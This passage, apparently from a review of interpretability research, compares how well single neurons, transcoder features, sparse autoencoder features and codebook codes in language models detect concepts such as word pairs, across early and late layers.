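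Several details weaken the result. In Gemma 2 2B, where neurons had their largest lead, Ye and colleagues found that a different transcoder slightly outperformed neurons on other tasks, so the choice of transcoder and tasks evidently matters as much as the type of unit. The main text describes the neurons as thresholded, but the methods appendix and the results table indicate that the probes used their full range of values. When Ye and colleagues kept only the ten largest neurons, probing accuracy fell by six points. The results on the 113 tasks therefore apply to graded neurons and don't establish how well on-off neurons detect concepts.

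AUC is a poor guide to precision when a concept is rare, and it may also favour neurons here. Suppose a transcoder feature fires on 60% of positive examples and no negative ones. Its precision is perfect, but the remaining positives tie with all the negatives at zero, so its AUC is only 0.80. Suppose a neuron's values follow two overlapping normal distributions, with the mean for positives 1.47 standard deviations above the mean for negatives. Its AUC is 0.85, but at 60% recall it also fires on about 11% of negatives. If one text in a thousand is positive, its precision is about 0.5%. Comparing the two units' precision at equal recall would therefore reverse the AUC ranking.

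### Specific concepts: 1,500 word pairs

Transcoders did better on one kind of task in particular, which was detecting word pairs, or bigrams, such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore built a larger test with 1,500 of them. They started from a billion tokens of web text and ranked word pairs by how much more often the words occur together than they would by chance:

$$\log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

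The chosen pairs had values between 5.26 and 14.30. With natural logarithms, the lowest value means the pair is about 190 times as common as chance would predict. Each test contained 1,600 examples of the pair and 1,600 near misses, half with only the first word and half with only the second. The researchers tested the first six layers of each model.

The main text gives neurons in Gemma 3 4B a mean AUC of 0.988, which is hard to reconcile with the detailed results for single neurons. In those results, the best single neuron averaged between 0.854 and 0.891, depending on the layer, while one transcoder feature averaged between 0.964 and 0.988. One transcoder feature therefore performed better than one neuron, but eight neurons together averaged between 0.982 and 0.991, separating the pairs from near misses about as well as one transcoder feature.

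Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested whether the units really represent the word pairs. For each pair, they took the unit that gave the best classifier, found the place in a large text where it was most active, and checked whether that passage contained the pair.

| Model | Units | Strongest example contains the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | published Gemma Scope transcoder | 75.6% |
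| Qwen 3 4B | neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | ordinary top-k transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Matryoshka transcoder | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | neurons outside the routed experts | 0.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | neurons in the routed experts | 20.1% |

The high AUCs are compatible with the 0.0% because a neuron can distinguish a concept from near misses and still respond more strongly to phrases outside the test, as Gurnee and colleagues found with their 21 compound words.

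The strongest example is a single point, so this test does not measure precision at matched recall. But the average over 1,500 pairs estimates the units' precision at the strictest possible threshold, where only one firing remains and a detector is usually most precise. If the correct share is close to zero even at that threshold, raising the threshold can't make the neuron a good detector of the pair. Accepting only a middle range of values might, but neither this test nor the codebook comparison allowed that.

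Results differ between transcoders almost as much as they do between transcoders and neurons. The Matryoshka transcoder for Qwen differs from the ordinary one mainly in its training, which repeatedly restricts it to the features before a randomly chosen cutoff in its feature list. Both had similar AUCs, but the Matryoshka features matched the word pairs about eight times as often. Whether an oblique, learned direction cleanly detects a word pair therefore also depends on the training method.

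Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model. Besides an MLP block that processes every token, each layer has 128 smaller blocks, called experts, and a router that selects eight of them for each token. The experts in one layer contain 128 × 704, or 90,112, neurons, almost nine times as many as a layer of Gemma 3 4B. With more neurons, more of them can specialize, which may explain the 20.1%. The router may also help, because a neuron in an unselected expert contributes exactly zero, much like an unselected code, and so can't respond to phrases that the router sends to other experts. The models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

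### Which examples does the judge see?

Shabalin and Piotrowski used sort evaluations, which measure whether a unit has one meaning and don't require choosing a concept first. They gave a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, ten pieces of text that activate unit A and ten that activate unit B, then asked it which of the two units another piece activates. They ran 500 trials for each setting. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

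Neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder features when the twenty examples came from the units' strongest activations, but they did noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range of activations that remained after thresholding. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues' warning about judging neurons by their strongest examples, and helps explain why neurons did so poorly in the 2023 survey, which sampled the whole range.

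The sort evaluation is also a fairly easy test. Telling a unit for apologies from a unit for chemistry is much easier than telling "social security" from "national security", so a unit that fires on all kinds of security could still do very well on this test. The scores also depend on one language model's judgments, and Shabalin and Piotrowski ran no systematic human evaluation.

A case study shows how a transcoder can improve on neurons at lower activations. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active. The transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons, including some that respond only to red. On tokens where one of these red features is active, the activations of a neuron it combines form a group separate from that neuron's other uses. The feature detects "red" in the same way that the sum of three neurons detected "social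 security", and finding it required no labeled examples of red.

### Do the same features return after retraining?

If a transcoder finds features that the model really has, training it again from different random starting weights should produce the same ones. Bricken and colleagues found encouraging evidence of this kind with autoencoders. For each of their four contexts, an autoencoder trained on a second transformer had a very similar feature, with correlations in activity between 0.85 and 0.92, although the researchers had chosen those features for their clarity.

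Shabalin and Piotrowski checked whole sets of features by training pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Each transcoder kept its 64 strongest features per token. They treated a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had one whose input and output weights both matched its own with a cosine similarity above 0.7. They also counted neuron features, whose input and output weights both match those of a single neuron by the same threshold.

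| Features in the transcoder | Recurring | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

About nine in ten neuron features recur at every size, but only about 1% of the other features do in the largest transcoder. Making the transcoder more than thirty times larger roughly doubled the number of recurring features, to about the number of neurons in the layer, counting each sign separately. This suggests that the features a transcoder learns reliably are to a large extent the layer's own neurons, although at one million features, slightly more than half of the recurring features are not neuron features.

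Results are less favourable to neurons for JumpReLU transcoders, which learn a separate threshold for each feature instead of keeping a fixed number of features active. One with 262,000 features had about 67,000 recurring features but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurred without matching a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski report this in an appendix without explaining it. It is a serious exception to their broader claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP block.

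Training may also be responsible for some of the instability. In the top-k transcoders, many features that did not match neurons had stayed close to their random starting weights, so they would differ between runs with different starting weights. The choice of starting weights also partly determines whether a transcoder's features resemble neurons. When the detecting directions started at neuron directions, 92% of them ended with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron, compared with 11% when they started at random.

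Ye and colleagues had found much less overlap between neurons and transcoder features. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, 3.2% of transcoder features matched a neuron. The researchers counted a match only when the cosine similarity between output vectors was above 0.9, which is stricter than 0.7. They also counted every feature once, regardless of how often it fired. Features that match a neuron fire much more often than others, so they make up a larger share of the transcoder's activity than of its feature list.

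A feature for a word pair can be an excellent detector even if another training run would not produce it. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are uncertain whether the original model truly represents the word-pair features. This uncertainty matters a great deal for explaining how the model processes a phrase like "social security", but not for finding every instance of the phrase in a text.

### An on-off reading of neurons

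Top-k thresholding keeps the largest neuron activations at each token and sets the rest to zero, so each neuron is either on or off. As in a codebook, whether a unit is selected depends on how it compares with the others. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe thresholding as a good way to turn continuous activations into "binary on/off values". It doesn't require retraining the model or learning new vectors, so neurons can provide an on-off reading without a codebook.

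Neuron features fit this interpretation well. In Gemma 3 4B, a threshold on a neuron's activation could usually predict when its matching feature would fire, and the feature typically fired about a third as often as the thresholded neuron. Such a transcoder feature is nearly the same neuron with a stricter threshold.

Ye and colleagues found that keeping only the ten largest neuron activations raised the description score from 0.710 to 0.772, almost to the level of the autoencoder, but lowered probing accuracy from 0.827 to 0.768. Thresholding removes weak activations that are hard to describe, but some of these help detect concepts. In the codebook comparison, Tamkin and colleagues set each neuron's threshold to match a code's recall. Matching a code with high recall would require a low threshold, in the range where neurons are least consistent.

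Thresholded neurons still differ from codes because those above the threshold keep their graded values, whereas a code always contributes the same vector. Quirke and colleagues found that setting the remaining features to exactly 1 lost more information. Thresholding also doesn't change a neuron's direction, so it can't give the neuron a meaning that its weights don't support. For example, even the strongest activations of neurons in the two ordinary (dense) models almost never matched the word pairs, while a good transcoder usually did. For such concepts, a learned direction appears to matter more than an on-off reading.

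None of these studies includes a codebook model or compares neurons with learned features on years or months at matched recall. The studies by Ye and colleagues and Arora and colleagues appeared at peer-reviewed conferences, but the one with the most direct evidence on detection is still a preprint. Months and years probably fall between the preprint's two kinds of task, since they are narrower than happy tweets and broader than a single word pair. Neither the neurons' lead on the 113 tasks nor their failure on the 1,500 pairs therefore applies directly to months and years.

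## How does the comparison change from early to late layers?

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested word pairs only in the first six layers of each model, and they used only layer 22 of a 34-layer model to check which transcoder features recur. Units at different depths have different functions, so a result from one depth may not hold at another. In the studies that report results by layer, codes and learned features look best in early layers, and neurons look better from the middle layers onward. But none of these studies tests all three on the same concepts at every layer, and some of the apparent effect of depth may come from what the researchers chose to look for.

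### Codes that come to share states

Tamkin and colleagues measured the share of pure codes in each MLP layer of the TokFSM network with one code at each place, using all possible two-digit and three-digit openings of a sequence. A state code is pure if it fires on only one of the 100 states, and a state-plus-digit code is pure if it fires on only one combination of a state and the digit after it. The share of pure codes was very high in what they call the first layer and lower in later ones. Their "first layer" is probably the second MLP block, because the first block processes one digit at a time and cannot identify a state.

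The number of active codes fits this pattern. The machine has 100 states and 686 state-plus-digit combinations. The second and third blocks use 1,027 and 943 codes, enough for each state and combination to have its own. The fourth block uses 247, so each code would have to cover at least three states or combinations on average.

Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the network first identifies the current state and later predicts the next token. Inputs that need different codes for identifying the state may not need them for predicting the token. For example, if 59 is the only successor of state 40 that begins with 5, then a 9 must follow the digits 4, 0, 5. If 39 is the only successor of state 18 that begins with 3, then a 9 must also follow the digits 1, 8, 3. Although the two inputs have nothing else in common, one code meaning "the next digit is 9" would work for both.

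Such cases should be common. If each state's ten successors are chosen at random from the 100 states, about 400 of the 686 combinations allow only one next digit. Only ten different predictions are possible for these 400 combinations, so a layer that encoded only the prediction could represent them with ten codes.

To test the idea, Tamkin and colleagues compared the next-token distributions of three-digit inputs that activate the same code. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between them was much smaller than between random pairs of inputs. TokFSM suits this test because its successors are random, so two inputs with similar continuations need not share any digits. In ordinary text, words with similar continuations often resemble each other in meaning or grammar, which would make it hard to tell why they share a code. The evidence is strongest if the distributions come from the finite-state machine.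 If they are the network's own predictions, sharing a code would make them more similar, because the block adds the same vector for both inputs.

This merging lowers a code's score as a detector of either input, but it doesn't make the code less systematic. If the two inputs in the example are equally common, a code that fires only on those two has 50% precision for each input but 100% precision for "the next digit is 9". Scoring late codes only against labels based on the input therefore underrates them.

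Purity is an imperfect measure too, because it counts codes rather than inputs. This overrates a layer where some codes cover several states. If 80 codes each fire on one state and ten codes each fire on two, 89% of the codes are pure, but only 80% of the states have a code to themselves. The test also uses only the beginning of a sequence. The code in the second block that fires on the 9 in "489" would look pure if 489 were the only opening that activates it, even though it also fires on the last digit of 04-89 later in a sequence.

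### Phrases early, contexts in the middle

Gurnee and colleagues find a different pattern among neurons, with overlapping neurons that detect compound words in early layers and seemingly dedicated neurons for contexts such as French text mainly in middle layers. Their "prime factors" neuron is in the second of six layers in the smallest Pythia model. In the one-billion-parameter model, which has sixteen layers, their examples for all 21 compound words come from the second to fourth layers, and the neuron for Go code is in the seventh. Neurons in Pythia's first layer can't detect phrases because that layer's MLP block depends only on the current token.

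Gurnee and colleagues attribute the pattern in early layers to the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces that often have little meaning alone. The model must first recombine these pieces into what they call a pseudo-vocabulary of words and phrases. This vocabulary may have far more entries than there are neurons, which makes it a natural candidate for superposition.

Looking for phrases one at a time can't show how much of a layer works this way. Gurnee and colleagues therefore look for a sign of superposition in the weights. For every neuron in every layer of the seven models, they calculate

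$$|w| \times b$$

where $|w|$ is the length of the neuron's input weight vector and $b$ is its bias. In their construction that packs features around a circle, this product is −0.54 for five features and about −11,400 for a hundred, so a strongly negative value may be a sign that many features share the space.

The early layers differed strikingly from the others, in the direction the construction predicts. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first 25% of MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest. In a sixteen-layer model, these are the first four layers, which include every layer their compound-word examples came from.

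I think the measure is better evidence that early neurons are selective than that each one responds to several features. Suppose a neuron responds only to "social security". "Social" and "security" each add 10 to its input, and its bias is −15. Both words together give 5, while either word alone gives −5, which the nonlinearity reduces to about zero. This neuron needs a clearly negative bias even though it has only one meaning. Early layers that detect many conjunctions of tokens would therefore have negative biases with or without superposition. The direct evidence that early neurons respond to several features is that they fire on unrelated phrases in ordinary text.

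The location of context neurons may also depend more on the contexts they detect than on any property of single neurons. Researchers using sparse autoencoders in 2025 also found language-specific features mainly in middle to late layers. A model needs several tokens to identify a language reliably, and it may need further layers to combine the evidence from them. If so, any kind of unit would detect French better in the middle of the network than at the start.

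### An early advantage that shrinks

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) also reported results by layer in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, one of the first applications of sparse autoencoders to language models. They trained the autoencoders mainly on the residual stream of small Pythia models. For each feature, GPT-4 wrote a description from five strongly activating pieces of text. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity on ten others, five strongly activating and five random. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In the second layer, for instance, a feature described as responding to the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55, and one described as responding to actions scored −0.11.

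The researchers compared 150 learned features per layer with four other sets of directions: single coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most. ICA finds directions whose values are distributed as differently as possible from a bell curve, which favours directions whose values are usually near zero and occasionally large.

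Learned features were far more interpretable than all four baselines in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 (counting from zero), the learned features scored about the same as ICA, and in the final layer they were hardly better than the baselines.

Cunningham and colleagues offer two explanations. Autoencoders may work less well in later layers, or the scoring method may. Later features build on earlier ones and can be more complex, and they may be best described by their effect on the output, which the scoring method doesn't measure. The method also relies on a language model that sometimes misses patterns involving the next or previous token. For example, one final-layer feature fires on tokens inside parentheses and makes a closing parenthesis more likely. It is easy to understand from its activating tokens and its predictions together, but the tokens alone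 might look like a mixture of dates, acronyms and phrases.

This resembles Tamkin and colleagues' account of late codes. In both cases, units near the end of the network that seem less clear may have a clear meaning that concerns what comes next in the text. The two measures differ, though, because a code's purity falls when it fires on a second state, while a learned feature's interpretability score falls when a description fails to predict its activity.

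The comparison with single coordinates is a weak test of neurons, because residual stream coordinates are not strictly neurons. Cunningham and colleagues found them no more interpretable than random directions. In this comparison, the researchers also set negative values to zero, which put the coordinates at the same disadvantage as in the codebook comparison.

The method had mixed success on MLP blocks. Many learned features were still more interpretable than neurons, but many others never fired. In a dictionary with twice as many features as there were neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score, leaving fewer usable features than neurons. In early layers, however, a large fraction of features were active. The result favours learned features in early layers, but the failures in later layers partly reflect the training methods of 2023. The transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski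 examined have many more active features than neurons in late layers.

### Where transcoder features turn into neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also measure, layer by layer, how much of a transcoder's activity comes from neuron features. In Gemma 3 4B, this share rises from near zero in the earliest layers to over half in the middle and later layers. The table gives the average share for the first and second halves of the layers in seven of the 13 transcoders they examined, using a similarity threshold of 0.7.

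| Model and transcoder | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, fewer features active | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 4B, more features active | 41% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43% | 35% |

The share rises in 11 of the 13 and falls in the other two, which are shown last. The two transcoders for Gemma 3 4B describe the same neurons, yet their shares in the first half of the layers differ by almost a factor of two, so the early share depends a good deal on the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski say that initialization and training affect this share, and suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic and so less useful for a transcoder to copy.

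These are shares of firings, not of features. In the second half of Gemma 3 4B, with fewer features active, neuron features account for 53% of firings but only 7.2% of the transcoder's features, because they fire so often. A researcher who uses the transcoder to find a common concept in a late layer may well end up with something close to a neuron, but nearly all the candidate features for a rare phrase still match no neuron.

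A related measurement shows that matching output weights are not enough in early layers. The researchers took features of Gemma 3 4B that write nearly the same vector as some neuron, and tested how well the neuron's activation predicts whether the feature fires:

| Layer | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median AUC | 0.911 | 0.555 | 0.873 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

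From layer 20 on, the paired feature and neuron respond to nearly the same tokens. In layer 10, the neuron's activity predicts the feature's activity barely better than chance, although both add about the same vector when they fire. Each value comes from about 30 to 40 pairs. Some of these pairs have very different input weights, so the figures describe a wider group than neuron features.

The same trend appears when Shabalin and Piotrowski count only features that influence a particular prediction. They traced these influences in up to 200 short texts per transcoder. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 25% of the influential features in the first third of the layers, 39% in the middle third and 60% in the last. Among the ten most influential features per token, the early share fell to 13% and the late share stayed at 60%. In the larger Qwen models, the middle third had the highest share.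 Shabalin and Piotrowski note that the low early shares agree with what Gurnee and colleagues found about superposition in early layers.

### Does a feature respond for the right reason?

A transcoder can reproduce a block's output on ordinary text without computing it in the same way. Suppose the block outputs the first of two inputs and the transcoder outputs the second. If the two inputs are always equal in the text, the transcoder's output matches the block's exactly. A small change to the first input alone would reveal the difference, because only the block's output would change.

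The Jacobian captures this. It is a table that gives, for every input and every output, how fast the output changes as the input changes. In the example, the block's Jacobian is (1, 0) and the transcoder's is (0, 1), so the cosine similarity between them is zero despite the identical outputs. For a transcoder, the Jacobian is a sum over the features active at a token:

$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\, e_f^{T}$$

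where $e_f$ is the direction that detects feature $f$ and $d_f$ is the vector it adds to the output. Because this is a sum, researchers can calculate it for neuron features and other features separately and compare each part with the block's Jacobian.

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similarity of about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone, while the other features reached only about 0.05. Across six transcoders for three sizes of Gemma 3, the similarity for neuron features almost exactly matched that of the full transcoder in late layers. The features that match no neuron scored around 0.1 at every depth except the last few layers, where they scored higher for reasons the researchers could not explain. Thresholded neurons, with as many active units as the transcoder, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder in late layers.

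The researchers say that all layers of Gemma 3 4B behave similarly. But in the earliest layers, almost no firings come from neuron features, so any agreement there must rest on very few features or be low overall. The Jacobian result therefore supports neurons most clearly from the middle of the network onward. That result is about how well a unit describes the block's computation, so a feature with low similarity may still fire on every "social security" and nothing else.

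### Is depth the cause?

Together, the results suggest that learned dictionaries help most in early layers, where there are many phrases to detect and each is rare. A layer has too few neurons to dedicate one to every phrase, but a dictionary with hundreds of thousands of entries can have a feature for many of them. Contexts such as French are fewer and last for many tokens, so a layer can more easily dedicate a neuron to each.

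In this explanation, what matters is the number and rarity of concepts, and depth matters only because different concepts are prominent at different depths. The studies mostly don't separate the kind of concept from depth. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate superposition with phrases in early layers, and dedicated neurons with contexts in middle layers. In the word-pair test, a single transcoder feature beat a single neuron by 0.09 to 0.13 AUC in all six layers tested in Gemma 3 4B, with no steady trend across layers. If neurons detect word pairs as poorly in layer 25 as in earlier layers, the transcoder's advantage depends on the kind of concept rather than on depth.

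A case study by Shabalin and Piotrowski comes closer to following a single concept through the network. They wrapped the text of *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of fixed width and looked for features that fire at a particular distance from the start of a line. Across all 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B, 142 features passed a fairly loose test, and 27 of them were neuron features, which began to appear at layer 18. In layer 20, seven of the eight clearest features had a matching neuron that peaked at the same position. But the residual stream also separates the positions clearly only from about layer 18, so early layers may lack neurons for line position because those layers hardly represent it.

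Many headline results don't show the effect of depth because they report only the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues report each probe's highest F1 across layers, and Shabalin and Piotrowski choose the best layer separately for each of the 113 classification tasks. Tamkin and colleagues compare every code with the best neuron anywhere in the network. Suppose a year code in an early layer has 90% precision, the best neuron in that layer has 40%, and the best neuron in a middle layer has 85%. Comparing the code with the best neuron in the whole network gives a gap of five points, while comparing it with the best neuron in its own layer gives a gap of 50. The first gap is the relevant one for someone who only wants to find years, and the second is more informative about how that layer represents them.

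The codes in the comparison may also come mostly from the first half of the network. The five example codes for Wikipedia text, including those for years and months, are in layers 1 to 9 of a 24-layer model, though the other codes in the test could be in different layers. A layer-by-layer test would use a list of years, months and phrases chosen in advance and compare the best code, learned feature and neuron within each layer at the same recall. Adding labels for the next token would show whether late units that seem imprecise are detecting what comes next.

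| Study | Unit and model | Measure | Early layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | Codes in the four-layer TokFSM network | Share of codes that fire on one state only | Very high once the network can identify states | Lower, as inputs with similar continuations share codes |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Neurons in seven Pythia models | Probes for phrases and contexts | Overlapping phrase neurons | Dedicated context neurons, mainly in the middle |
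| Gurnee and colleagues | Neurons in seven Pythia models | Weight length times bias | Strong sign of superposition in the first quarter | Much weaker sign |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Autoencoder features in the residual stream of a small Pythia model | How well descriptions predict activity | Far above all baselines | Similar to ICA in layer 4, little advantage in the last layer |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Neurons and transcoder features in Gemma 3 4B | AUC on word pairs, one unit at a time | 0.85–0.89 for neurons, 0.96–0.99 for features | Not tested |
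| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Transcoder features in Gemma 3 4B | Share of firings from neuron features | Near zero at first, 22% on average over the first half | 53% on average over the second half |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Neurons and transcoder features in three Gemma 3 models | Similarity to the MLP block's Jacobian | About 0.1 for features that match no neuron | Neuron features match the full transcoder, and thresholded neurons score higher |
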